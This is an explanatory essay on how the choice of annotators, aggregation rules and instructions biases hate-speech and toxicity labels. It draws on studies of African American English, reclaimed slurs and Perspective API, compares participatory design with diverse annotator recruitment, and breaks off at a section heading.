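# Participatory design and diverse annotators as remedies for bias in subjective language labelling

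## What a subjective label is and how the choice of annotators biases it

A subjective label is a recorded judgement, such as "toxic" or "offensive", on which competent people can differ without either being mistaken. Two careful readers will agree on whether a sentence is in French, but they may disagree on whether it is insulting, because that often depends on who wrote it, who is reading it and the history between them. Software that moderates online discussion learns to recognise insults from examples, so researchers and companies collect large sets of posts and have people label them. These people are called annotators, and together they form the dataset's annotator pool. A classifier, a program that sorts new posts into the same categories, then learns to reproduce the pool's judgements.

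A system trained on these labels affects people who had no part in the labelling. Its affected community consists of the people whom the posts target and the people whose speech the system will classify. Since the late 2010s, several studies have found classifiers that flag harmless speech from some of these communities far more often than harmless speech from others. Researchers have proposed two remedies. One is participatory design, in which the people affected by a system share in decisions about it. The other is to recruit annotators who differ in background and belief. Both assume that different annotators or different instructions would have produced different labels.

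### From a post to a gold label

A Black Twitter user might greet another with a tweet containing a reclaimed slur, a word that outsiders have used to demean a group and that some of its members now use among themselves, often as a sign of friendship. No word is reclaimed for everybody, and *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) treats reclamation as relative to the speaker, the observer and the word. The greeting would probably enter hate speech research through a widely used corpus of about 25,000 tweets that Thomas Davidson and others published in 2017.

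*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites a figure that fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. A random sample would therefore waste most of the annotators' time, so most teams first search for posts that contain suspicious words. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and counted 73 that selected posts by keyword. Davidson's team started from 1,000 terms in HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary. The greeting contains a slur, so a search of this kind picks it up, usually without the conversation around it.

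Next the team fixes the categories, "hate speech", "offensive but not hate speech" and "neither", and at least three crowd workers label each tweet. Suppose two of them choose "offensive" for the greeting and the third chooses "neither". The usual kind of classifier needs one answer per post, so the team applies an aggregation rule, which turns several annotators' labels into what the model learns from. The simplest rule is majority vote, which Wang and colleagues found in 48 of their datasets. Under this rule, "offensive" becomes the greeting's gold label, the single label treated as correct when a model is trained or tested.

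At this step, the gold label records how two out of three people took the greeting as if it were a fact about the greeting. Other rules keep more of the information. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) explains that the developers of Perspective API, Google's widely used service for scoring the toxicity of text, train it on the share of annotators who call a text toxic, so three votes out of ten become a score of 0.3.

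The team then uses the gold label in both training and testing. During training, the program adjusts itself until its predictions match the labels, and if a slur occurs mostly in posts labelled "offensive", the slur itself becomes evidence of offence. During testing, the team holds back part of the dataset and counts how often the classifier returns the gold label. If the classifier labels the greeting harmless, the team counts that as an error. Because the same two votes determine the label in both training and testing, a high test score cannot show that the votes were one-sided.

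Wang and colleagues explain that majority voting assumes that a true answer exists and is worth having, and that agreement among annotators points to it. Both assumptions are reasonable for identifying French. For the greeting, the first is doubtful, and the second depends on who the annotators are.

### Careless work, vague questions and one-sided pools

A label can be wrong because the annotator did not read the post. These errors are mostly random, so adding annotators tends to cancel them out. They are hard to find by comparing annotators with one another, since people who did read the post also disagree. Rahman and colleagues instead broke the judgement into smaller questions and checked whether each annotator's own answers were consistent.

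Attentive people also give bad labels when the question is vague. In the pilot phase of the same project, annotators marked many pornographic tweets as hateful. They had evidently read the tweets, but the instructions had not made clear enough what "hateful" excluded. The team rewrote its guidelines and based its results only on the 4,999 tweets labelled under the final version. Instructions can also be vague about the kind of answer wanted. If a project does not tell annotators whether to apply one given rule (prescriptive labelling) or give their own view (descriptive labelling), it will collect a mixture of the two.

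The remaining cause of bias is a pool of annotators whose views differ from those of the people affected. The labels will then be one-sided even if the annotators are diligent and the question is clear. Nobody has made a mistake that a supervisor could correct. Outsiders also cannot easily check for the problem afterwards, because 78 of the 135 datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues came without any information on the annotators' demographics.

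Dataset builders usually judge the quality of their labels by how far annotators agree, and the most common measures include Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Suppose two annotators label ten posts. They both say "toxic" on four, both say "not toxic" on four and split on two, so observed disagreement is 2 in 10, or 0.20. Ten of the twenty labels are "toxic" and ten are "not toxic", so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.62. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Now suppose they both say "not toxic" on eight posts and split on the other two. They still agree on 80% of the posts, but eighteen of the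 twenty labels are now "not toxic", so two random labels would differ only 19% of the time. Alpha drops to about −0.06, because two people who said "toxic" rarely and at random would also be expected to agree on about eight posts.

Alpha does not separate the three causes. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label posts containing slurs that each community has reclaimed. All were in-group annotators, meaning that they belonged to the group the text was about. Alpha, averaged over the questions about each post, was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs; researchers usually call 0.80 high. Some disagreement arose because the questions did not fit the posts. A few tweets used one slur in its British sense of "cigarette", and another referred to an actual dog. Through interviews, the researchers traced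 other disagreements to the annotators' own histories with the words. A high alpha can also mislead, since a pool of like-minded outsiders may agree almost perfectly on a label that most of the affected community would reject.

### What a majority vote does to a minority view

A simple example shows the effect of a one-sided pool. Suppose that 20% of annotators in the group would call the greeting toxic, and 70% of those outside it would too. If 10% of the pool belongs to the group, a randomly drawn annotator says "toxic" with probability *p* = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65. With three annotators, "toxic" wins the majority vote when at least two choose it, which happens with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.72.

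| In-group share of the pool | One annotator says "toxic" | Majority of 3 says "toxic" | Majority of 101 says "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 72% | about 99.9% |
| 50% | 45% | 43% | about 16% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | practically never |

The greeting is the same in every row, but its gold label depends on who is recruited to annotate it and, with three annotators, a good deal on chance.

The last column shows the effect of hiring more annotators to reduce the role of chance. With 101 annotators from the first pool, about 66 will say "toxic", and the count almost never falls below the 51 needed for a majority. A larger panel is more likely to return the majority view of the pool. Proportionate sampling does not help. If the group makes up 10% of the population, a proportionate sample of 101 people contains about ten of its members. Even if all ten answered "not toxic", the other 91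 would outvote them more than 99 times in 100. In this example, large panels tip towards "not toxic" only once in-group annotators exceed 40% of the pool, the point at which *p* falls below one half.

The label in the first row leaves the in-group's view out of the data entirely, even though 80% of the in-group, the people best placed to understand the greeting, saw no harm in it. One can still defend that label by arguing that a gold label should record what most people think, but one has to accept this loss. Using only in-group annotators has the same defect on a smaller scale, because the label then leaves out the 20% who did see harm.

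### African American English and the labels of 2019

The gap between 20% and 70% is invented, but *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) first made researchers take such gaps seriously. It concerned African American English (AAE), a group of dialects that many Black Americans and some other people use. The team estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE from its vocabulary, using the 2017 corpus and a second one of about 100,000 tweets. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first corpus and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

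Classifiers trained on the labels also showed the pattern. The one trained on the 2017 corpus wrongly marked as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets whose gold label was something else, compared with 9.0% for tweets in English typical of White users. This gap was not visible in the classifier's accuracy, which was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%). These figures are compatible only if at most about one in eight AAE tweets in the test set had a gold label other than "offensive". When the team ran the classifier on a separate collection of 56 million tweets, it labelled AAE tweets "offensive" about twice as often as White-aligned ones. Interpreting this as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and the team stated this assumption.

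Sap and colleagues tested whether the annotators contributed by running an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They collected five labels for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with a different group of workers in each. One group saw only the text, one saw the text and its likely dialect, and one saw the text and its author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

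| Question | Text only | Dialect shown | Race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both drops in the first row were statistically significant, but in the second row only the effect of race was. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the experiment that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text, which seems right. It is less clear what the experiment shows about the annotator pool. The added instructions told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE, which gave them a rule as well as information. The team acknowledged that some workers may also have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. The study showed that the same sort of annotators give different labels when the question changes, but it did not compare the answers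 of White workers, who made up about three quarters of the pool, with those of Black workers.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and were surprised to find no significant difference between White and Black annotators' offensiveness ratings of posts in African American English (AAE). Annotators' beliefs mattered more than their race. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservative annotators and those attached to traditional values rated AAE posts as more offensive. Conservatives were also more likely to rate posts containing a reclaimed slur as racist. Race made a modest difference on anti-Black posts, which Black annotators rated at 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White annotators at 3.59.

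This weakens the simplest reading of the 2019 findings, in which White annotators mislabel a dialect that Black annotators would have understood. A smaller gap between the two groups' rates would also reduce the effect of recruitment in the worked example. With the original figures, replacing a pool that is 10% in-group with an entirely in-group one lowered the chance of a "toxic" majority among three annotators from 72% to 10%. If the in-group rate were 45% and the out-group rate 55%, the same change would lower it from 56% to 43%. How much recruitment can achieve depends on the size of this gap, which varies with the kind of post and with how the annotators differ.

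The evidence of bias in the classifiers themselves has held up much better. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including the 2017 corpus that Davidson helped build, and all of them assigned AAE tweets to the abusive categories more often. Comparing only tweets that shared a keyword usually reduced the difference but did not remove it. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, replaced swear words in AAE tweets with milder equivalents, and the share of tweets classified as hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. The dialect's grammar made little difference. This is what one would expect if the classifiers had learned from keyword-selected posts to treat particular words as offensive. Resende and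 colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found bias against AAE expressions in most of six well-known tools, even after controlling for grammar and meaning. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, measured average toxicity scores 1.8 times as high for AAE text in one popular model.

Using a language model to label text does not avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations on pairs of messages written to have the same content, one in AAE and the other in standard American English. Eighteen of the models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was about nine percentage points.

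### Whose views datasets match

AAE is a single American case. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked more generally whose judgements existing datasets and models resemble. They took 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, and 300 descriptions of everyday conduct from Social Chemistry, a dataset about what is socially acceptable. Volunteers relabelled them on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. The 1,096 volunteers came from 87 countries and gave 16,299 labels. For each demographic group, the team averaged the answers to each item and correlated the averages with the original labels.

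On Dynahate the correlation was 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for everyone else. It was 0.69 for White participants, 0.56 for Black participants and 0.43 for Latino participants. Social Chemistry's labels also matched White, college-educated people from English-speaking countries more closely, and non-binary people matched both datasets less well than men or women did. The groups that matched most closely also resembled the original annotators. Dynahate's annotators were mostly young, White, British women who spoke English as their first language.

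The real differences between groups are probably smaller than the measured ones. White participants gave 1,831 hate speech labels, about six per post, and Black participants gave 287, about one per post. An average of six people's answers is steadier than one person's answer, so it correlates more strongly with almost anything. The pattern was also less regular for models than for datasets. White participants, for example, had the lowest correlation of any ethnic group with Perspective API's scores. Santy and colleagues warn that averages conceal variation within each group, and alpha for the hate speech task was only 0.44 among White participants and 0.34 among Black participants.

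Later work on Perspective API suggests that how closely its scores match annotators' judgments also depends on who the annotators imagine is speaking. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether a moderation system should report each post, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. For posts with the slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, the share of annotators who said the post should be reported differed from the Perspective score by 0.42 on average when the imagined author was Black, and by 0.14 when the imagined author was an outsider. Only six people labelled these posts, so the exact values mean little. The direction of the difference is consistent with the example of the greeting, which the software scores much as if a stranger had sent it.

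### Two remedies for two different decisions

Santy and colleagues list participatory design and the recruitment of diverse annotators as separate items among their recommendations, though people often mention them together. The two affect different steps in producing a labelled dataset. Participatory design changes who decides what the labels mean. Members of the affected community may have a say in which words the search uses, what counts as "offensive", what annotators see besides the text, and what happens when annotators disagree. Diverse recruitment changes who applies the labels after others have made those decisions.

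A project can adopt participatory design or diversify its annotators without doing both. A community panel might add a rule that a reclaimed slur used between members of the group is not offensive, and a pool made up entirely of out-group annotators might then label the greeting inoffensive if they could see who was speaking. The 2019 experiment on dialect and race similarly gave new instructions to the same kind of workers, except that the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. A project might instead keep its instructions and recruit a pool that is half in-group. In the worked example, this would lower the chance of a "toxic" majority among three annotators from 72% to 43%, but the people who originally chose the keyword list, the categories and the voting rule would still control them.

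## Deciding whose judgement the labels should record

A label of "toxic" on the greeting could mean that the tweet breaks a written policy, that most people would find it toxic, or that most Black readers would. One of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a policy might forbid a slur in every use even though hardly anyone inside or outside the group minds the greeting. Until a project decides which meaning its labels should record, it cannot tell which labels are mistaken or which annotators would do better. Many projects don't decide. Wang and colleagues found no definition of hate speech in 23 of the 135 datasets they examined, and another 71 reused a definition from earlier work.

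### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that every natural language processing (NLP) project should choose openly between prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply the rule in the guidelines, and descriptive labelling, in which they give their own views. An engineer whose classifier must enforce a company's content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what different people consider hateful needs descriptive ones.

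The choice between prescriptive and descriptive labelling determines how the team should treat disagreement. Under prescriptive labelling, a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines did not settle the case, and the team can correct either. A gold label makes sense here because the guidelines are supposed to give one answer. Under descriptive labelling, the disagreement may be what the team wants to study, and a majority vote discards it. However, the team then has no agreed answer to help it catch careless annotators.

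Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They took 200 tweets from the 2017 corpus on which the original annotators had disagreed, half of them labelled hateful. Sixty crowd workers in the UK, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labelled all 200. One group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. Another said whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, and could consult detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the second group with only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

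| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha. The correction is large here because the figures in the first row imply that people answering at random, with the same mix of answers, would have agreed about 67% of the time.

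The control group is the most useful for anyone building a dataset. Its members disagreed as much as the people who gave their own views, and on much the same posts, which suggests that annotators given only a short definition rely on their own opinions. The greeting probably got its gold label this way, since Davidson's annotators worked from a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph. Röttger and colleagues could not clearly assign that corpus to either approach, and they rated only five of the eleven datasets they reviewed as very close to one or the other.

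A kappa of 0.78 on posts that had already divided people is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the rule is good. Prescriptive labelling shifts power over what counts as hateful from the annotators to whoever writes the guidelines, though no guidelines cover every post, and annotators use their own judgement on the rest. This is why Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse pool of annotators even for prescriptive work.

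Small differences in the question can also change the answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. People were less willing to say that a rule had been broken, perhaps because they had the penalty in mind. A team that asks annotators whether a post contains a slur, and then treats every "yes" as a violation, may therefore build a stricter system than its annotators would want.

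### Matching the remedy to the purpose

A team that chooses descriptive labelling still has to decide whose opinions it wants. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that surveyed a targeted group rather than the public, asking women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. Labelling can therefore have three purposes, and the two remedies serve them differently.

| What the label records | Whom to ask | What disagreement means | Where affected people can change the result |
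|---|---|---|---|
| A rule's verdict | Trained annotators who know the rule | A mistake, or a gap in the rule | Mainly in writing the rule |
| The population's view | Many people, in proportion to the population | Divided public opinion | Very little, if the group is small |
| The targeted group's view | Members of that group | Divided opinion within the group | In framing the question and in labelling |

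Participatory design helps most when annotators apply a rule (prescriptive labelling), while recruiting diverse annotators helps most when a project collects their opinions (descriptive labelling). Wang and colleagues observe that a small, hand-picked pool suits prescriptive work, because the team can train the annotators and discuss hard cases with them, whereas descriptive work needs a larger pool.

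The population's view is hard to obtain. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States are disproportionately White and young, and Fleisig and colleagues add that a few very active workers can supply most of a dataset's labels. Röttger and colleagues think a representative spread of opinion would take dozens of annotators per post, if not hundreds. A team that gives three crowd workers a short definition therefore gets neither the label a rule would require nor a fair sample of public opinion.

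### What members of a targeted group may know

One reason to give affected people priority is that they may be better judges. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) puts this more strongly than most, and objects to treating hate speech as a matter of personal opinion at all. It argues that offence is an individual reaction, but hate depends on whether a text expresses a prejudice or stereotype that exists in its culture. By this standard, the claim that women need protecting is sexist even if no reader takes offence. If this is right, "hateful" is not a subjective label, because a reader who misses the stereotype has made a mistake.

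They also argue that annotators differ in skill. They rely on standpoint theory, the philosophical view that what people can know depends on their social position, and doubt that any guidelines can make up for missing experience. For example, outsiders may overlook stereotypes that sound like compliments. The belief that Asian people in Western countries are high achievers has led others to vilify them for achieving too much and to assume that they lack social skills.

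Fleisig and colleagues argue that an annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but if that annotator understands a post better than the others do, the prejudice may be in the average. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) likewise argues that members of a targeted group often differ from the majority and may know more about the context. Such people are scarce on general crowd-work platforms, according to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), so a majority vote would go against them.

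It is difficult to test whether annotators from the targeted group judge better. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which White annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism, but calling one group less competent already assumes that the other group's labels are right. The argument is stronger where the relevant knowledge can be checked. In the reclaimed-slur study by Chance and colleagues, one tweet paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. Perspective API's score for the tweet was 0.62 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if it came from an in-group author. Someone who recognises the lyrics knows a fact about the tweet that the software missed.

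Group members do not always have such knowledge. Another tweet in the same study mentioned a "lemonade moment", which one in-group reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. As described earlier, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White annotators on posts in AAE. Being an insider probably helps a lot with some posts and hardly at all with others.

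### Who pays for mistakes and who has a claim to a say

A second argument concerns the harm that errors cause and does not depend on what annotators know. When a classifier misses hate speech, the people targeted have to read it, and when it flags harmless speech, somebody loses a post or an account. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, note that both kinds of error often fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. Averaging everyone's labels ignores this because it gives equal weight to people who would bear very different consequences.

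Suppose a post has probability *q* of being hateful, leaving up a hateful post does harm *m*, and removing a harmless one does harm *w*. Removing the post does less expected harm than leaving it up when *qm* > (1 − *q*)*w*, or equivalently when *q* > *w*/(*m* + *w*). This threshold is 0.5 if the two harms are equal, and 0.75 if removing a harmless post is three times as bad as leaving up a hateful one.

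The people who suffer these harms are well placed to say how large *m* and *w* are, but being harmed by an error does not make anyone better at estimating *q*. Their experience is therefore a clearer reason to give them influence over policies and thresholds than to have them label every post. Labelling is also a burden, as Fleisig and colleagues warn, and asking a minority to do more of it may be unfair if the group gets no better service in return.

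People within one group may also want opposite things. One interviewee in Chance and colleagues' study wondered whether removing a post to spare one person would be worth harming others who use the word in it among themselves.

Fortuna and colleagues also argue from justice. They call defining hate speech a political task because the definition determines which groups the system protects and what kinds of speech it penalises. On this view, people have a claim to help make the rules that govern them, even if outsiders could label just as accurately. They recommend design justice, an approach in which researchers put the experience of affected communities ahead of their own expertise and the communities share ownership of the result.

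This seems to me the hardest of the arguments to dismiss, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes want.

 

Having a right to help write a labelling rule does not entitle people to have their own labels prevail. Everyone whose speech the system classifies, including users outside the targeted group, could claim a say on the same grounds.

### Objections to asking the group

One objection to selecting annotators by identity is that it decides the result in advance. *ModelCitizens* (2025) argues that in-group labels should be the gold standard. In-group and out-group annotators disagreed about 27.5% of the posts in its dataset, and adopting that standard settles all those disagreements in the in-group's favour. But any other choice of annotators also settles them, and hiring whoever is available on Mechanical Turk does so less openly. A project can answer the charge of hidden bias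 by stating whose view its labels record.

The worry that volunteers differ from the rest of their group is harder to answer. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* opens with a journalist offering to give up a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò does not dispute that social position affects what people know. The abstract of a 2020 talk at CEPPA, a philosophy centre at the University of St Andrews, calls this idea "entirely unobjectionable" and traces the problem to the practice of deference. According to the summary in Cooper Union's *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022), the people worst affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, underemployed or without internet access. An online call for annotators will therefore reach few of them.

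Platforms also serve everybody, and it is not obvious that one group should decide what all users may post. This is a good reason to use prescriptive labels on a general platform, but it does not justify returning to a majority vote among crowd workers, who represent neither the policy nor the users. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that marginalised communities can name the discrimination they face without also deciding whether to remove it for every reader. This works less well when a post has several targets. Of the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues used, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs, and one annotator was uncomfortable judging posts that also mentioned groups they did not belong to.

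Specialists might judge better than either the public or the targeted group. Zeerak Talat's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), published under the surname Waseem, compared feminist activists with crowd workers. According to Chance and colleagues, the crowd workers labelled more text as hate speech than the activists did. This counts against the suspicion that activists apply the label too readily, but without an independent standard nobody can say whether the activists' labels were more accurate. The comparison also does not separate the effects of training and experience, since a feminist activist may well have both.

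### Disagreement among insiders about reclaimed slurs

The remaining objection is that communities are themselves divided. The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Chance and colleagues, published in April 2026. They gathered about 12,000 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the b-word, then kept 100 for each slur that a toxicity classifier rated either highly toxic or not toxic. They used the networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML to recruit members of the communities that had reclaimed the words. Fifty-four people filled in the screening form, and 21 completed the task for a $45 gift card each. The paper is inconsistent about how many worked on each slur, but its tables imply six each for the n-word and the anti-gay slur, and nine for the b-word.

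The annotators answered up to seven questions about each post. The instructions asked them to draw on their own experience and not to answer as representatives of their communities, so the design was descriptive. The table gives alpha for four of the questions and the average for all seven.

| Question | n-word | Anti-gay slur | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is this, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
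| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Should a system report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Should a system report it if the author is outside the group? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average of all seven questions | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The averages include an optional question with an alpha close to zero, but without it they rise only to about 0.09, 0.17 and 0.24. The question about derogatory use is a rough test of Cercas Curry and colleagues' distinction, because in the instructions "derogatory" concerned the speaker and "offensive" the effect on the reader. Agreement was highest on this question, as their account implies it should be, but 0.33 is still far below what one would expect if experience enabled insiders to recognise contempt reliably.

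For every slur, the annotators were generally more willing to report a post if they imagined that an outsider had written it. The share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 54% for the n-word, from 29% to 56% for the anti-gay slur and from 41% to 56% for the b-word.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why members of the same community label differently. Both interviewees who had worked on the b-word grew up hearing it mainly as an insult and met friendly uses later, at college or on social media. One said that some lines, without context, "could be nothing or hate speech". A trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur, because it seemed to belong to cisgender gay men. The recruiters had counted this person as in-group, but the interviewee regarded the word as out-group language. Both interviewees on the n-word thought that only insiders should use it, although one had grown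 up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common.

The comparison with Perspective API is weaker evidence. Across all three slurs, its "identity attack" scores differed from the annotators' reporting rates by an average of 0.30 for an imagined in-group author and 0.22 for an outsider, and the team concluded that the software is better calibrated to outsiders. Most of the gap between those two averages comes from the n-word. For the anti-gay slur the differences were almost equal (0.31 in-group, 0.30 outsider), and for the b-word the in-group difference was smaller (0.18 in-group, 0.22 outsider).

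The method also treats a score of 0.6 as a probability of 60%, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* why this is wrong. The developers train the system on shares of votes, but they scale its scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half not, and the scores do not correspond to annotator agreement. No post containing the n-word scored below 0.40, so the scores were likely to be closer to the 54% reporting rate than to the 24% rate, whatever the software had learned about authors. The general conclusion is still plausible, because Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Perspective over-moderated reclaimed slurs. Researchers will be unable to check it on new posts after December 31, 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

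The annotators had no training and saw posts without the surrounding conversation or any information about the author, which probably lowered agreement. The sample was tiny, and people in AI networks are unusually well educated and familiar with content moderation, so they may differ from other members of their communities in the way Táíwò describes. Chance and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise. They also had no out-group annotators, so the study cannot show whether insiders agree more or less than outsiders would. The crowd workers who gave Röttger and colleagues their own views reached a kappa of 0.20 on different but also difficult posts, which is similar to many of the figures here.

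### Low agreement and the single gold label

A group can have low internal agreement and still label posts very differently from other groups, so agreement within groups does not show whether the choice of annotators matters. Suppose annotators label many posts like the greeting in the earlier example, and each annotator has a 20% chance of calling a post toxic if they belong to the group and a 70% chance if they don't. Alpha, which measures whether annotators distinguish the same posts from one another, would be about zero inside both groups, because no post is more likely than another to get the label. Yet the groups would differ by 50 percentage points, and replacing one with the other would reverse most majority votes.

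Agreement can also be low without anyone answering carelessly. Suppose that three of six annotators would report every outsider's use of the n-word and the other three would report none. Each annotator would be perfectly consistent, but alpha would be about −0.20. A milder split of this kind might explain the −0.06 in the table.

HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, provides some evidence of such differences in standards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined its posts on the border between hateful and offensive. Two annotators' highlights overlapped by an average of 0.59 when they chose different labels and 0.57 when they chose the same one, where 1 means identical highlights. Most annotators were evidently looking at the same words, although two people can highlight the same slur and still understand it differently.

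The findings of Chance and colleagues therefore count against using a single in-group gold label, and against assuming that any few members can speak for their community. They also weaken the strongest version of the argument from knowledge, which holds that experienced annotators should agree. They leave the arguments from cost and justice largely intact and give no reason to prefer outsiders' labels. Chance and colleagues consider in-group views necessary but not sufficient. A project can record the share of members who object to a post instead of a single answer. It can also ask the community to agree on a written rule, though the study did not test whether its 21 participants could have done so.

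### A short guide with two projects

Whose judgement the labels should record depends on who will act on them and how. If a large platform wants a classifier to enforce its hate speech policy, the labels should record whether each post breaks that policy, so a single gold label per post is appropriate. The platform should involve affected groups while it can still change the policy, which should specify how to treat reclaimed slurs that members of a group use among themselves. If the answer depends on who is speaking, annotators and the classifier will both need information about the speaker. The platform can then train a small but varied pool of annotators, ask them whether each post breaks the policy, and treat disagreement as a reason to correct a label or rewrite a guideline.

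A Black students' association that wants to hide hurtful posts on its own discussion board should use labels that record what its members think. It should recruit beyond the committee and the most active users, ask each person whether they would want a post hidden, and keep every answer. It should not expect high agreement or treat a low alpha as failure. The members can then decide how many objections are enough to hide a post, which is a decision about the harms *m* and *w*. If they would rather ban certain uses outright, they should write that rule down and label the posts again under it, because the earlier answers record what people thought of the posts, not whether the posts break the rule.

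## Involving the affected community in defining and running the project

The platform and the students' association both have to settle definitions, and both can ask the people affected to help. Those people's influence can vary enormously. Involvement could mean that a company emails a draft policy to three charities, or that a cooperative's members can vote to close the project.

*Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing* (Caselli, Cibin et al., 2021) traces participatory design to Scandinavian trade unions, which wanted workers to shape the technology they would use. Its nine principles for language technology start with the design process, in which researchers should expect conflict as well as consensus, treat the design as disordered and unfinished, and avoid assuming that a community exists in a settled form before the project starts. When building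 tools, they should remember that language data comes from people, treat those people with respect instead of merely collecting their text, and keep adapting a tool after its release. They should also produce text that meets people's needs rather than imitating how people write, accept that a community may refuse to take part, and mediate between research goals, funders and local politics.

These principles are advice rather than findings. Caselli and colleagues drew them from their own experience, mostly in Europe, and from two invented scenarios. In April 2021 they also searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for the word "community" and got 100 results. Only nine of the papers engaged with a community of speakers, and none gave that community a direct part in the design.

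### From consultation to shared control

In 2023, Fernando Delgado and others proposed a scale of participation that runs from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the project. *Participatory Design for Positive Impact* (Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 59 publications Delgado's team reviewed described consulting people rather than giving them ownership.

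The table below applies a shorter version of the scale to a labelling project. Under consultation, community members give their opinions and the team decides. Under collaboration, the community and the team decide together. Under shared control, the community can also overrule the team or stop the work.

| Step | Consultation | Collaboration | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing partners | The team picks people to interview | Community groups suggest people, who stay for the whole project | Community groups choose their own representatives |
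| Agreeing the purpose | People comment on a finished proposal | People help to write the proposal | People can change the aim or turn the project down |
| Drafting categories | People comment on the team's definitions | People and team write the definitions together | No definition stands without the community's approval |
| Piloting | Annotators report unclear questions | Annotators and team discuss disagreements | The community decides when the scheme is ready |
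| Revising | The team chooses which comments to accept | Both sides agree on each change | The community can reject the team's changes |
| Labelling | People label what they receive | People can also add posts and propose labels | People also help to set the workload and pay |
| Licence and upkeep | The team asks for views on the licence | People help to draft the licence | A body with community members decides who may use the data |

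A project can have different levels of participation at different steps. Wilson and colleagues worked with a Scottish careers service on a chatbot and let the service's staff decide what it should do, which they classed as ownership, but the young people who would use the chatbot had no such power. Shared control is not always the best choice because it takes a lot of people's time, and Wilson and colleagues advise against treating ownership as a target for every project.

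### Choosing partners

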